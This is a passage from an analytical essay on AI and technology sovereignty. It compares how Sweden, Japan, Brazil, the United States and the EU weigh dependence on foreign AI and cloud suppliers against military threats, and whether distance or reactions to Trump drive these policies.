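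Japan has also taken a small precaution against relying on American companies. In 2023 the government provisionally approved a Japanese company, Sakura Internet, to supply its official cloud alongside Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It kept all four American suppliers, so this was more like adding a backup than replacing them.

Other Asian countries near China have made similar choices. India banned dozens of Chinese apps after a deadly border clash with China in 2020 and joined Pax Silica in February 2026. At the signing, Helberg presented the pact as an answer to economic coercion and blackmail (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). Ragas's *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* suggests that the Philippines could use its place in the initiative to obtain deeper defence commitments. That would trade technology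 ties for protection, much as in Sweden.

A government can join a bloc that many of its citizens distrust. Some people in the Philippines dislike the trade, and tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

**Brazil** is the best test of the three because it has no great power next door to push it towards a distant protector. Its capital is almost 7,000 km from Washington and much farther from Moscow and Beijing. If distance no longer mattered, fear of American AI should be easier to see in Brazil than in the other two.

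Brazil's national defence policy names no enemy and concentrates on the Amazon and the South Atlantic. Brazil sent armoured vehicles to its northern border in late 2023 because neighbouring Venezuela was threatening to annex part of Guyana, and the easiest land route there runs through Brazil.

Brazil's technology policy does aim to reduce dependence on foreign companies. In July 2024 the government announced an AI plan worth 23 billion reais, about 4 billion dollars, which includes a supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese. A year later the United States put tariffs of 50 per cent on many Brazilian goods and imposed sanctions on a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December 2025. These measures gave Brazil more reason to worry about American suppliers, but it had already announced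 the AI plan.

Brazil wasn't in the initial Pax Silica grouping (NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). It has stayed on good terms with both Washington and Beijing where it can, and hasn't sought a military ally against either. If it had, AI might not have been the reason, because American forces seized the president of neighbouring Venezuela in January 2026.

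| State | Threat in its defence plans | Whom its technology policy guards against | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Russia | China; the United States to a growing extent, through the EU | No |
| Japan | China, also North Korea and Russia | Mainly China | Mostly |
| Brazil | No named state | Foreign suppliers in general, most of them American | No |

Technology policy in Sweden and Brazil targets more distant states than defence policy does, as one would expect if distance limits armies much more than suppliers. Japan, Sweden and Brazil also differ in how freely they can distrust American technology. Japan and Sweden need American help against a nearby threat, and both have joined Pax Silica, while Brazil has no such need and hasn't joined. Distance therefore still affects technology policy indirectly, through the neighbour that a country wants protection from. Three countries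 can only illustrate this, and a test would need many more.

### American fears of Chinese models

The United States is far from its main AI rival too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The news site The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs' examples of users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

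The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models. Brussels has proposed similar measures against American cloud companies. In both cases, politicians want sensitive public work to use domestic suppliers instead of ones 6,000 km or more away.

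With downloaded models, a cut-off is less of a worry than hidden flaws or reliance on Chinese updates. The fear also can't come from distance or foreignness alone. Americans use open-weight models from Mistral, a French company, and no committee chair has called for their removal. Unlike France, China is a military rival, with a very large army, navy and nuclear force. The House report shows that a distant AI power can alarm American politicians, but China alarmed them well before it had good models.

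Commercial motives also affect American policy on China. Reiners writes that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it thought the controls would only help Huawei gain customers. A government that saw China purely as a threat would have been more reluctant to sell it chips for building better AI.

### Fear, industrial policy or Trump?

Sovereignty programmes have at least three possible explanations. Governments might be balancing, in a limited way, against America's power to cut them off. They might mainly want to help their own companies. Or they might be reacting to President Trump.

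Industrial policy is part of the EU's motive. European cloud companies want public contracts, and politicians want AI jobs. But Meyers (2026) argues in *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that the package focuses more on reducing risk than on promoting European strengths. If Brussels only wanted to protect its companies, it would have less reason to grade services by how vulnerable they are to foreign orders, or to treat Canada as a partner in building sovereign cloud services.

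The timing gives some support to the third explanation. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) describes a debate that was evenly divided until recently, with most member-state governments pointing to the lack of local alternatives to American companies. The Lowy Institute's *Global powers and world leaders* (2026) reports that the share of Australians who trusted the United States to act responsibly fell from 56 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026. Between the 2024 and 2025 polls, the United States changed presidents, but its technical ability to cut off customers changed comparatively little. Tech Policy Press's *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It’s a Weapon* argues that other countries had long put up with American control of the internet because Washington used it with restraint.

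The June suspension, on the other hand, can't explain the European package, which the Commission had published nine days earlier.

Trump can't be the whole explanation either, because Canada and Brazil announced their AI plans in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In January 2025 Biden's administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most EU countries, including Poland, but Trump withdrew it before it took effect. *How Trump’s Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in February 2026 to oppose other countries' data sovereignty measures, but the Lowy Institute's *Data sovereignty* traces the same position through successive administrations.

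A fourth possibility is that governments want to control powerful companies, wherever they come from. Weymouth (2025) argues in *Digital Disintegration* that governments are turning to sovereignty to contain private companies' power over infrastructure, because international rules are designed to discipline states. A minister who worries that Microsoft might close an account on its own initiative may support the same cloud law as one who worries that Trump might order it to.

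Two future observations would help to separate the first three explanations. The first is what happens after a new American president takes office in January 2029. If Europeans trust that president and the programmes then fade, the programmes were probably a reaction to Trump. The second is how the EU treats a competitive cloud company from Canada or Japan. Officials who fear an American cut-off would probably welcome it, while officials who want to protect European companies would probably keep it out.

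| Explanation | Programmes after a trusted president takes office | A Canadian or Japanese cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Limited balancing against American capability | Continue | Welcome |
| Industrial policy | Continue | Excluded |
| Reaction to Trump | Fade | Welcome |

Once governments have built data centres and given contracts to local companies, those companies will lobby to keep the money coming, so a programme that began as a reaction to Trump could outlast him. New spending after 2029 would therefore be better evidence than old commitments that governments still feel threatened. A legally binding American guarantee of access would be an even better test, because it would reduce the danger without giving European companies any more business, but Washington has not offered one.

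None of this would show whether distance matters. For that, it would help to compare countries that rely similarly on American technology but are at different distances from the United States. Canada and Australia are a reasonable pair. Both are rich, English-speaking allies that use American cloud companies and share intelligence with Washington. Australians' trust in the United States has collapsed. Canada, which borders the United States, has sought a new partnership in Europe. Australia, about 16,000 km away, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and Canada was not among the countries that signed that day.

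Walt would expect this pattern if distance still shaped alignment. But Trump has talked of annexing Canada and not Australia, and Australia wants American help against China, so the two governments might have made the same choices whatever their distance from the United States.
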